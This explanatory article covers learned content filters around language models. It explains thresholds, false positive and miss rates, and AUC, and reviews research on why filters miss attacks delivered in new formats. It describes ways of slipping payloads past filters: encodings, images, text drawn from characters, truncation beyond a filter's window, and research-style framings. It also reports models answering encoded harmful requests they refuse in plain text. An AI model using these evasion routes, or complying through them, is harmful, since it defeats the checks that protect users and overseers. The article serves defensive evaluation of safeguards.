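# Why learned content filters miss attacks in new formats, and how the gap can be narrowed

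## What a learned content filter is and how its errors are counted

A content filter is a program that scores each incoming message, file or request before anything acts on it, and blocks or flags those whose score passes a threshold. A *learned* filter gets its scoring rule from training on examples labelled harmful or harmless, rather than from a hand-written list of forbidden words. Email providers have long used learned filters against spam, and security companies use them against malware. AI developers now put the same kind of classifier around large language models, mostly to stop people from getting help with things like cyberattacks or biological weapons.

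The guarded system is whatever acts on content after the filter passes it, such as a language model that answers a request, a program that opens an attachment, or a person who reads the mail. Developers usually also train a guarded model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats the filter and the model's refusals as separate layers: its jailbreak tests measure the refusals with the production classifiers switched off. Either layer can therefore stop an attack that the other misses, for example when the filter blocks a harmful answer that the model has written.

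### From labelled examples to a decision

Training starts with items labeled 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. People can assign the labels by reading real traffic. Developers can also generate the examples, as Anthropic does for the classifiers around its model Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff write a "constitution", a set of rules about which content is allowed, then generate training data from those rules and train the classifier on it.

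A classifier works on numbers, so the next step turns each item into a list of them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give a case simple enough to write out. They take the internal activations of Google's Gemini model, which are the lists of numbers that the model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) on its way to an answer. In their simplest filter, the activations are averaged over the whole prompt to give one list, x. The filter multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

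score = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights w and the constant b are the parameters, and training finds good values for them. It starts from arbitrary values, scores every training example and computes a penalty, which is −ln(p) for a harmful example with score p and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. A harmful prompt that scores 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1, while one that scores 0.1 gets about 2.3. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the total penalty and repeats, in this case for 1,000 passes over the data. Larger filters have millions or billions of parameters, but the principle is the same. Training looks for the parameters that best separate the two sets of examples the developers supplied, and it uses no definition of harm.

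The score becomes a decision only when somebody picks a threshold, τ. The filter fires when the score exceeds τ. The system may then block the request, pause the task, or queue the item for a human. It may also hand the request to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with biology questions to Fable 5.

Filters differ in what they read. An input filter scores the request before the guarded system acts on it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested one such filter, Meta's text-only Prompt Guard 2, as a production baseline. An output filter scores what the model writes. The Fable 5 biology classifiers score both requests and outputs. An activation probe, like the one in the formula above, is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of the raw text. Google has deployed such probes in Gemini, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company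 added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. Probes save money because the guarded model computes its activations anyway, whereas having a second language model read every conversation can double the bill.

Some filters combine these types. A reply can look harmless on its own but be harmful in light of the question, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the request as the model writes the reply. Hired testers found serious vulnerabilities in it at about half the rate they did with separate input and output filters.

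Developers also chain filters. In the two-stage system of Cunningham and colleagues, a classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more accurate classifier that needs more compute and makes the decision. Kramár and colleagues instead use two thresholds. They accept the probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and use a full language model for scores in between. With about 8% of prompts going to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the error bars are wide. A false alarm at the first stage of such a chain leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the first stage can flag much more traffic than a lone filter could.

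### Payload, delivery format and kinds of attack

The payload of an attack is the harmful request or instruction it carries, and the delivery format is the form in which the payload arrives. For example, let the harmless question "What time does the library close on Sunday?" stand in for the payload. Somebody can type it into a chat box, photograph it on a handwritten note, bury it on page 40 of an attached document, or convert it into an encoded string of letters and digits. A guarded system that recovers the question will give the same answer in every case, but the filter receives four different inputs, and a text-only filter receives nothing from the photograph.

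*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between two parts of a malicious prompt, the exploit and the payload. The payload is the question the attacker wants answered. The exploit is the part that gets the model to comply, and it can be reused with any number of payloads. Some exploits use persuasion or role-play in ordinary prose, while others consist largely of a change of delivery format, such as an encoding or a switch to another language.

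A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model comply with a request that it was trained to refuse. Some developers use the word more broadly. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it covers any technique that gets past a model's safeguards, including filters. Prompt injection is text placed in material that a model processes so that the model follows it as an instruction. For example, a web page or email may contain a line addressed to the AI agent that will read it, which OpenAI calls indirect injection. In direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Indirect injection often harms the model's own user, who asked for something ordinary like a summary of the morning's mail. Fomin's test collection mixes jailbreaks, prompt injections and plain harmful requests, so a single accuracy figure for "attacks" can average over different problems.

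### Two kinds of error

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of attacks that it lets through. With a lower threshold τ, the filter catches more attacks but also flags more harmless items.

Anthropic's classifier deliberately blocks some requests that are probably benign, a band the company calls a "safety margin". It made this margin larger for cybersecurity questions to Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. In a companion post on the cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and accepts blocking a large fraction of the low-risk ones so that fewer high-risk ones get through. A better classifier can block fewer benign requests without letting more harmful ones through. When the company rewrote its biology rules and retrained the classifier on them, biology-related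 fallbacks to the weaker model dropped by about 85% in its tests, and it reports that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research content. It doesn't give miss rates from before and after the change, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from better discrimination and how much from a more lenient boundary.

A filter's false positive rate and miss rate both depend on which items it is tested on. Kramár and colleagues track nine rates for a single probe. Their false positive rates cover, among other things, unrelated everyday prompts and "hard negatives", which are harmless prompts that closely resemble attacks. Their miss rates cover short attacks, attacks spread over several turns, attacks inside long documents, existing jailbreaks, and attacks generated by an automated tester. When they set the threshold, they give the most weight to false positives on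 everyday traffic.

The reason for that weighting is that attacks are rare. In an invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter catches 95% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. The filter catches 95 attacks, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests. That is about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags are correct.

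| False positive rate (invented example) | Attacks caught | False alarms per day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9%, or 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7%, or about 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49%, or about 1 in 2 |

The table makes the lower rows look better than they would be in practice, because it holds the catch rate at 95%. Raising a real filter's threshold to get from the first row to the second would also let more attacks through, so keeping the catch rate at 95% requires a better filter.

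Published systems span this whole range. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude rate the safety of each conversation right after it responds. At a 1% false positive rate, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because the comparison is with another classifier, these figures leave out harmful conversations that both miss. A 1% rate is tolerable here because the flags feed an offline review and block nobody, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. A filter that refuses requests immediately has to flag far less. In several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of the chats in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their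 final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 flags per million. Even if those 500 included all 100 attacks in the invented example, four flags in five would be false.

### What a high AUC leaves out

Research papers often summarise a filter's performance in one number that needs no threshold, the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the false positive rate at every threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, with ties counted as half. A filter that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

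Most of that curve covers false positive rates too high for any service to operate at. Rates below 0.1% take up one thousandth of the plot's width, so a filter that catches nothing at those rates loses at most 0.001 of AUC.

Two more invented filters, run on the same million requests, both have an AUC of 0.99 but catch very different numbers of attacks at a low false positive rate. In the first, every attack scores below the top 1% of harmless requests and above the other 99%. Someone reviewing requests from the highest score down would read about 10,000 harmless ones before reaching an attack, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% the filter catches no attacks. In the second, 98 of the 100 attacks outscore every harmless request, and the other two outscore about half of them. This filter can catch 98 attacks without a single false positive.

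AUC also doesn't account for how rare attacks are, and the test sets used to compute it seldom resemble real traffic. In Fomin's collection of 105,000 samples, 47% are malicious. On that mix, almost 99 out of 100 flags from the filter in the table's first row would be correct, whereas more than 99 out of 100 were wrong above, with the same false positive rate and miss rate. The miss rate at a stated, low false positive rate is more informative about deployment, if it is reported with a description of the harmless traffic used to measure the false positive rate.

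### Old examples, new attacks

Even that figure holds only for data like the test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a filter was trained on and the data it receives in use. In Piet and colleagues' formal definition, the mix of prompts that arrive may change over time, while the correct label for any given prompt stays fixed. Some shift is unintentional, as when users start pasting in longer documents. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

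Attackers, however, have a reason to cause this shift. A filter's harmful training examples are records of past attacks or examples that developers wrote with known attacks in mind, and the error rates a developer publishes usually come from more of the same. The attacker chooses the next delivery format after the filter has been trained and tested, and can keep the payload unchanged. Piet and colleagues found that the miss rate of a detector trained on one month of jailbreaks rose from 0.2% to 5.5% within nine months, even though they assume the attacks' writers were not trying to evade it. A low miss rate on past attacks is evidence about future attacks only to the extent that the two look alike to the filter, and the attacker has a lot of control over that.

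## Content the filter cannot read but the system behind it can

A filter and the system it guards usually process the same file or message separately, each converting it into usable input in its own way. Attackers can use any difference between the two conversions to deliver an old payload.

### From arrival to use

Suppose someone scans a handwritten copy of the harmless question from earlier, "What time does the library close on Sunday?", and puts the scan on page 40 of a PDF attached to an email. A text-only filter has to score the email before an AI agent reads it and replies.

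The filter's software first parses the email, identifying the types of file it contains and taking them apart. It may skip file types it doesn't know, and it can't open a file locked with a password that only the recipient has. It then extracts the text. If a page is a picture of handwriting, the extraction returns nothing for that page, although an agent that accepts images can read it. The software reports no error, and the filter scores only the other pages.

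Truncation can also hide content from a filter. Small filters accept only a limited amount of text at once. The filter described in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* has a window of 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 English words, so if the software passes along only the beginning of a document, the filter never receives page 40, even if it is typed text. Tokenisation then splits the text that does arrive into tokens, usually differently for the filter and the guarded model. A misspelled word may be split into fragments that had no meaning in the filter's training data, while a larger model trained on far more text still recognises the word.

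The filter scores only the text that remains after these steps. If the score is low, the agent gets the original email and PDF, not the extracted text.

An attack can succeed simply because the filter reads less text at once than the model it guards. *GuardNet* (2026) cites a test by Y. Zhou and colleagues in which Prompt Guard 2 missed every attack of one type that exploited its short window. According to them, no single stretch of the input contained enough of the attack to raise the filter's score, but the guarded model read the whole input and could piece the instruction together.

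Meta recommends splitting long prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. This catches a payload that fits inside one segment, but not one whose meaning depends on several. It also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a harmless document of 100,000 tokens were split into 196 segments, each with a hypothetical 0.1% chance of setting off the filter independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.999^196, or about 18%. Segments of one document resemble each other, so the real figure would probably be lower, but still well above 0.1%.

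Some filters have no way to represent certain content. AI agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a program and the values to give it, such as an email program, a recipient and a message. Prompt Guard 2 takes one plain string and labels it benign or malicious. Other filters take a user's message and at most one reply. A developer can convert a tool call to text, but the filter's training data may not have contained that format. Whether an action such as deleting a folder is harmful also depends on what the user asked for, which the text of the tool call doesn't include.

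### Three reasons for the same miss

In a log, a missed attack looks the same whatever caused the miss. There are three causes worth separating, because they need different repairs.

The payload may never reach the filter in readable form, as with the scanned page. More training examples won't help a text-only filter detect such a payload, because it isn't in the filter's input.

In other cases the filter receives all the words, but its training data contains no similar examples, such as when a request is in a language missing from that data. Labelled examples in that language should help if the filter is large enough to learn from them.

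Finally, the filter may score the attack higher than nearly all harmless content and still pass it, because the score falls below the operator's threshold. Lowering the threshold catches the attack but also produces more false positives, and someone has to measure how many.

Encoded strings fall between the first two cases. All the information is in the string, and a small filter can be trained to recognize strings that look encoded. But harmful and harmless encoded strings look much alike, so the filter would have to decode them to tell them apart, and a small filter may be unable to learn decoding from examples.

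### Spam sent as pictures

In 2006 and 2007, email providers faced a large volume of spam that their filters could not read. Spammers, many of them promoting cheap shares or pills, put their advertisements in images and left the body of the email blank or filled it with innocuous prose. Filters at the time mostly judged words, so they scored the prose rather than the image the recipient looked at.

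Filter makers tried two approaches. One was optical character recognition, software that converts pictures of text into text, which an existing word-based filter could score. It worked on clean lettering but took far more computing than scoring the words of an ordinary email. Spammers responded with speckled backgrounds, wavy lines and mixed colours, which made the lettering hard for software to read but still legible to people. Websites were already using the same trick in CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that visitors had to type to prove they weren't programs.

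In the other approach, developers trained classifiers on properties of the image itself, such as its dimensions, file size and range of colours, instead of the words in it. These classifiers needed less computation and were less affected by distorted letters. But because they relied on appearance, a legitimate flyer full of text could resemble spam, and a new style of spam image could require new training examples.

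In 2007 some spammers moved the same kind of advertisement, with nearly the same sales pitch, into PDF attachments, and for a while into spreadsheets and audio files.

### A model that understands more than its safety training covered

The spam filters of 2006 screened messages for people, who could read content that the filters couldn't. A similar gap can exist within a single language model. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why models trained to refuse harmful requests still answer some of them. One is competing objectives, where an attack sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. The other is mismatched generalization, where a request arrives in a form that the model understands but that its safety training didn't cover.

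The second argument is that a language model may be able to follow instructions in a format where it hasn't learned to refuse, and it then responds as though it had never had safety training. The model first trains on an enormous and varied collection of text, from which it learns to handle encodings, ciphers, rare languages and odd layouts, whether or not anybody intended this. Safety training comes afterwards and uses a much smaller and less varied set of examples.

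Wei and colleagues tested language models on 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. Asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude v1.3 answered none. When the researchers put the requests into a standard text encoding and asked for encoded replies, GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests. The researchers classed 91% of its outcomes as unclear rather than as refusals, and they attribute this to its inability to understand the encoded text.

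The same experiment shows that the mismatch is a matter of degree. When only the request was encoded and the reply was to be in plain language, GPT-4 answered 9% of requests and Claude v1.3 answered none, and both refused nearly all the rest. Refusal therefore largely carried over to encoded requests, and most of the attack's success depended on encoding the reply as well. The researchers had no access to the models' training data, so they could only infer the cause from behaviour. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the mismatch explanation a prominent hypothesis and the causes insufficiently understood. The models tested are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

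Wei and colleagues extended the argument from refusals to filters. A filter that can't decode a string can't flag an encoded request or an encoded answer, so checking the output doesn't automatically make up for a weak input filter. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a condition they called "safety-capability parity". They also expected the problem to grow, because each new ability of the guarded model may add a format that a weaker filter can't read.

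### Small filters in front of capable models

Making the filter as able to read content as the system behind it would take a lot of compute, because a second large model would have to read every message. Testing can partly settle whether small filters are good enough, but two benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 produced different results.

The earlier one favours parity. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared five specialised filters with general language models that they simply asked whether a user's question was harmful. GPT-4 caught about 87% of plainly worded harmful prompts and 87% of jailbreaks, with a false positive rate of 1.5%. The original Prompt Guard caught about 55% of jailbreaks and 5% of plainly worded harmful prompts. (The headings for these two columns appear to be swapped in the published results. The breakdown by type of harm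 supports the reading given here.)

The 5% figure isn't entirely fair to Prompt Guard, which Meta built to recognise attack techniques, not harmful topics. But re-encoding a request is itself an attack technique, and Mariaccia and colleagues found that Prompt Guard and another filter, LLM Guard, missed simple re-encodings even though they recognised some elaborate jailbreaks.

The follow-up, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), however, found that a small filter can match a large general model, and run several times faster, when harmful requests are in plain language. It tested 33 systems, again including both specialised filters and general models. Qwen3Guard, a specialised filter with 8 billion parameters, caught 94.9% of the plain-language harmful requests and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones, taking about 0.2 seconds per prompt. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught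 93.5% and took 0.7 seconds.

The general models had higher median detection of jailbreaks than the specialised filters on three of four datasets. They also flagged fewer harmless requests written in the form of a jailbreak, with a median false positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 50.4% for the specialised filters. On prompt injection, two specialised filters did better than every general model, although the general models were told to look for harm and not for injected instructions.

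Comparisons within model families fit parity less well. If a filter's misses depended mainly on its capability, larger and newer models should miss fewer attacks, and mostly they didn't. Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model caught 68.3% of jailbreaks and its 3-billion-parameter model caught 74.4%, though the larger model had a lower false positive rate, 9.7% against 29.3%. Of OpenAI's two open-weight models, the larger caught more jailbreaks, 88.2% against 67.3%. One possible explanation is that even the smaller general models can read most of the formats in the test, so extra capability mainly improves their judgement about what they read.

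Text drawn as a picture out of ordinary characters was the one format that almost no system handled. Of the 19 systems that Waibl and colleagues ran on jailbreaks, 17 caught less than half of these prompts, and the median catch rate was 11.6%. The other two also flagged most of the harmless prompts drawn in the same way, so they were probably reacting to the format. The general models did worse than the specialised filters, with a median of 10.1% against 43.1%.

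The benchmark doesn't test whether any guarded model can act on the drawn text, so it is hard to say how dangerous this gap is. Filters guard models like the general ones in the comparison. If such a model can't read the letters when asked to judge the text, it may not be able to read them when asked to respond to it either. The miss matters when the guarded system has some extra means of reading, such as more time to reason or a program it can run on the input.

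In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, under a cryptographic assumption, there are language models for which no prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. They require the filter to be faster because an operator with enough compute to run a filter as powerful as the model could use the filter's model instead, which would itself need to be aligned. The result rules out a general proof that a much faster filter works no matter which model it guards. It doesn't show that filters fail for any model now in use, because Ball and colleagues prove only that such models exist and concede that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way.

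The theorem applies to filters that lack access to the model's internals, so it does not rule out activation probes. If the guarded model has recovered the meaning of an image or an encoded string, a probe may be able to find that meaning in the activations. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested detectors on five attacks against models that accept images. Their own detector, which reads activations from many layers, had an AUC of at least 0.9997 for every attack on each of three models.

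Access to the model's internals didn't guarantee reliable detection across attacks. GradSafe, an older detector, also uses internal information, but on one of the three models it had an AUC of 1.00 against one attack and 0.06, far worse than guessing, against another. The AUCs also don't measure each detector's miss rate at a low false positive rate.

### Converting content before scoring it

Normalisation can narrow the gap with fewer resources than a larger filter would need. It converts content into a standard form, usually plain text, before the filter scores it. Software can decode an encoded string, run text recognition on an image, or render a web page as a visitor would see it and extract the visible text. Rendering helps because the text stored in a file can differ from the text shown on the screen.

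Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, tested decoding in a small filter. Their software finds encoded strings and replaces them with the decoded text and a note that it was decoded. A compact model then turns the prompt into a list of 384 numbers for a classifier to score. At the default threshold of 0.25, the filter caught all 100 encoded harmful prompts. Without the decoding step, it caught 7, and the average score fell from 0.63 to 0.09. The preprocessing took less than 0.1 milliseconds per request, compared with about 35 milliseconds to compute the 384 numbers.

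That is a large gain for almost no computing time, but the test covered only one encoding, for which the researchers had already written a decoder. It also included no harmless encoded strings, which programmers often paste into chatbots, so it doesn't show how the filter treats them.

Even deciding what to decode is hard. Ahmed and colleagues give a formula that flags text as encoded wherever four characters in a row belong to the encoding's alphabet. That alphabet includes all ordinary letters and digits, so the formula flags the word "what". A working version needs stricter rules, and each rule leaves some encoded strings undecoded.

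Other kinds of normalisation have greater drawbacks. Text recognition has to run on every image, including millions of ordinary photographs, and it makes mistakes. Formats can also be nested, such as a picture inside a document inside an archive, so the software has to repeat the process up to some limit. Each added converter also creates security risks because it opens untrusted files.

Developers can write decoders only for formats that somebody has anticipated, and nobody has a complete list of the formats a capable model can read. Wei and colleagues listed obfuscations at the level of characters, words and whole prompts, and described the space of possible schemes as vast. They also had models disguise requests in whatever way the models chose, and the models found forms they could read back.

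An operator can avoid part of this problem by passing the model only the text that the filter scored. A scanned page that the filter couldn't read then doesn't reach the model. But the model also loses every chart, photograph and table layout, which makes this approach unusable for many services. The approach doesn't help with an encoded string either, because the string is already text and the model may decode it. Blocking everything the filter can't read is stricter, and it would stop ordinary encrypted attachments from banks and lawyers.

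Normalisation does not help against an attack that is already in plain words. Ahmed and colleagues also tested 60 structured prompts, which hide a harmful request inside a harmless-looking frame such as research or education. The filter caught none of them at its default threshold and all 60 when they lowered the threshold to 0.03. However, the published false positive figures are inconsistent, so it is unclear whether lowering the threshold is an easy fix.

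| Test | Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 encoded prompts, no decoding | 0.25 | 7% | not given |
| 100 encoded prompts, with decoding | 0.25 | 100% | about 5–6% (implied) |
| 60 structured prompts | 0.25 | 0% | about 5–6% (implied) |
| 60 structured prompts | 0.03 | 100% | 0 of 2,000 (reported) |

Ahmed and colleagues do not report a false positive rate at a threshold of 0.25 for the classifier they used in these tests, though they report 5.4% for a simpler alternative. Their other results allow a rough estimate. The classifier caught 95.9% of 2,568 harmful prompts, or about 2,463, and 95.2% of its flags were correct. It therefore wrongly flagged about 124 of the 2,000 harmless prompts, or about 6%. The reported accuracy implies a rate closer to 5%.

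Lowering a threshold can only add flags. If 5% of the harmless prompts score above 0.25, at least 5% score above 0.03, so the reported false-positive rate of zero at 0.03 can't be right for the same prompts. According to the preprint, most of the structured attacks also score between 0.019 and 0.023, below the 0.03 threshold that supposedly caught them all. The preprint looks unfinished in other ways, with placeholder text where the author biographies should be. The result for decoding doesn't depend on these numbers, but the claim that the lower threshold adds no false positives does, and it needs an independent test.

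That test should use different harmless prompts. The 2,000 in the current test were general requests from a public collection, but a lower threshold is most likely to affect real researchers and teachers, whose questions resemble the attack. Waibl and colleagues included harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, and every specialised jailbreak detector they tested flagged more than a quarter of them.

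The useful range of thresholds was also narrow. The filter caught 75% of the structured prompts at 0.04, 58% at 0.05, and none at 0.07, so another family of prompts with slightly lower scores would need a lower threshold. Ahmed and colleagues suggest using the low threshold only for prompts that show signs of a structured attack, such as a research framing. Most ordinary users would then be unaffected, but like decoding, this works only for patterns that someone has already listed.

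## How far detection falls on attacks from outside the training data

Researchers usually train and test a filter on different parts of the same collection. In five-fold cross-validation, they shuffle the labelled examples, split them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. Each round tests the filter on prompts it hasn't trained on, but it has usually trained on very similar ones.

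Suppose a collection contains 200 jailbreaks, each a different harmful question pasted into the same role-play story. A random five-way split puts about 160 in the training set and 40 in the test set. A filter that has learned to recognise the story catches all 40, but the test doesn't show whether it would catch jailbreaks that use a different story.

The source of a prompt can also reveal its label, because large test collections combine existing datasets, many of which contain only attacks or only harmless text. In Fomin's collection, six of the 17 datasets used for testing are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, including an archive of old office emails. A filter can label the whole archive correctly by recognising its layout, without learning anything about attacks, but it may then fail if an attack arrives by email.

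### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A held-out-source test removes this advantage, because the filter trains on nothing from the dataset, attack family or period that it is tested on. Fomin's version is called leave-one-dataset-out, and it works as follows:

1. Collect K labelled datasets, D₁ to D_K.
2. Set one of them, Dᵢ, aside.
3. Train a new classifier on all the others.
4. Score every prompt in Dᵢ with that classifier and compute the result.
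5. Repeat until each dataset has been set aside once.

In symbols, the result for dataset i is

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and M is a measure such as accuracy or AUC.

Fomin tested activation probes on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, holding out one whole dataset per round. Two datasets use the same system prompt, so Fomin merged them for testing, which left 17 rounds. For a probe on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. This drop does not appear on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide. The AUC on those was 0.997, because their prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts.

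| Model that the probe reads | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset held out | Reported gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, not 16.5.)

A drop from 0.996 to 0.912 means that a randomly chosen attack scores below a randomly chosen harmless prompt about 8.8% of the time instead of 0.4%, or 22 times as often.

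Some of the drop could come from the way Fomin calculates it. A dataset that contains only attacks has no AUC of its own, so the AUC of 0.912 comes from a single ranking of the pooled scores from all 17 rounds. Each round has its own classifier, and a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. Datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts avoid this problem because each has its own AUC. Those AUCs ranged from 0.994 down to 0.655, so pooling can't account for the whole drop.

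### Results for individual datasets

The results behind the average vary widely between datasets. For the six datasets with official test sets, Fomin compares the Llama probe's accuracy on those test sets with its accuracy when the whole dataset is held out of training. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

| Dataset | Content | Same source in training | Whole dataset held out |
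|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | jailbreaks, injections, harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | jailbreaks, harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | harmless office emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | injections, harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | injections, harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron emails are all harmless, so the probe's 82.6% accuracy on them means a false positive rate of 17.4%. At the same threshold, it flagged 0.4% of Dolly, a dataset of ordinary questions and instructions. Fomin's overall false positive rate of 6.8% averages over such datasets, so it would badly mislead someone who wanted to use the probe in an email assistant.

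Results also differ within one type of attack. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the probe caught 90.8% of those in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench.

Detection rates on one model also don't predict detection rates on another. InjecAgent is a dataset of prompt injections hidden in the tool responses an AI agent receives. When InjecAgent was left out of the training data, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of these attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Model size doesn't fully explain the difference, because a probe on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B caught 28.7% or 64.8%, depending on which layer it read.

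The zero may understate what the Qwen probe picked up. It means that no InjecAgent prompt scored above 0.5, but these prompts could still have scored higher than most harmless ones. On the Llama model, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some held-out datasets to 0.73 for another. But an operator has to choose a threshold before the new attacks arrive, so a badly placed threshold is still a failure.

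Holding out one dataset can still overstate detection of new attacks if a similar dataset stays in the training data. Fomin therefore also held out whole categories of attack. Detection of harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because AdvBench and HarmBench are similar and training on one had helped the filter detect the other. Detection of jailbreaks and indirect injections fell by only about a further percentage point.

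### Comparison with deployed guard models

Fomin ran two of Meta's guard models, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, on the same prompts. The table below compares each guard model with the probe, whose threshold is set to give the same false positive rate. The probe's figures are for held-out datasets on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Filter | False positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injection | Password extraction |
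|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |

At a 3.0% false positive rate, the probe catches about twice as many jailbreaks and indirect injections as Llama Guard 3, which does much better on plain harmful requests. At 0.4%, the probe does worse than Prompt Guard 2 on everything except harmful requests. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that the probe outperforms both guard models on indirect attacks at matched false positive rates.

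Neither guard model accepts InjecAgent's tool descriptions as input. The probe caught 87.9% of the InjecAgent attacks at a false positive rate of 3.0%, but 24.3% at a false positive rate of 0.4%.

The comparison may also favour the guard models. The probe's training data included nothing from the dataset it was tested on, but Fomin doesn't establish whether Meta trained its models on any of these public datasets. This possible advantage doesn't affect the drop in the probe's own results. The probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks at its default threshold, which flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts, but only one in five at a false positive rate of 0.4%.

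Text classifiers show a similar drop. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained two compact language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on prompts from three public datasets. On new prompts from the same datasets, RoBERTa caught 96% of attacks and DeBERTa caught 94%, at a false positive rate of 5%. On a mix of HarmBench attacks and harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset, RoBERTa caught 58% and DeBERTa caught 52%. On a third collection, of prompt injections and harmless prompts from Qualifire, a version of RoBERTa with added hand-written rules caught 31%.

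Those classifiers had only 694 training prompts, so a commercial filter trained on far more data might see its detection rate fall less. On the other hand, Akinrele and Gowda reset the threshold on each test collection to hold the false positive rate at exactly 5%. An operator can't do that for attacks that haven't arrived yet, so the catch rate or the false positive rate would probably be worse in use.

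They also tested an existing product, the prompt-injection scanner in LLM Guard, and its performance varied widely between outside sources. On the Qualifire prompts, it caught more attacks at low false positive rates than any of their own leading models. On another collection, where the harmless prompts contain suspicious words such as "ignore", it caught 0.3% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%.

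### Public prompts and newly written ones

Public datasets are also a problem because developers may have trained their guard models on the same prompts that testers later use. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested guard models on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 prompts written for the study. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

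Young attributes the large drop to overfitting to public benchmarks, possibly because the benchmark prompts were in the training data. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the 145 new prompts, far less than Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop, so the small sample doesn't explain that drop. The margin is larger than Granite's 6.5-point drop, though, so Granite's performance may not have fallen at all. Young's margin is also calculated as if the prompts were independent draws, but a small team wrote them around nine themes. Only 28 prompts cover the theme that filters missed most, requests presented as corporate business.

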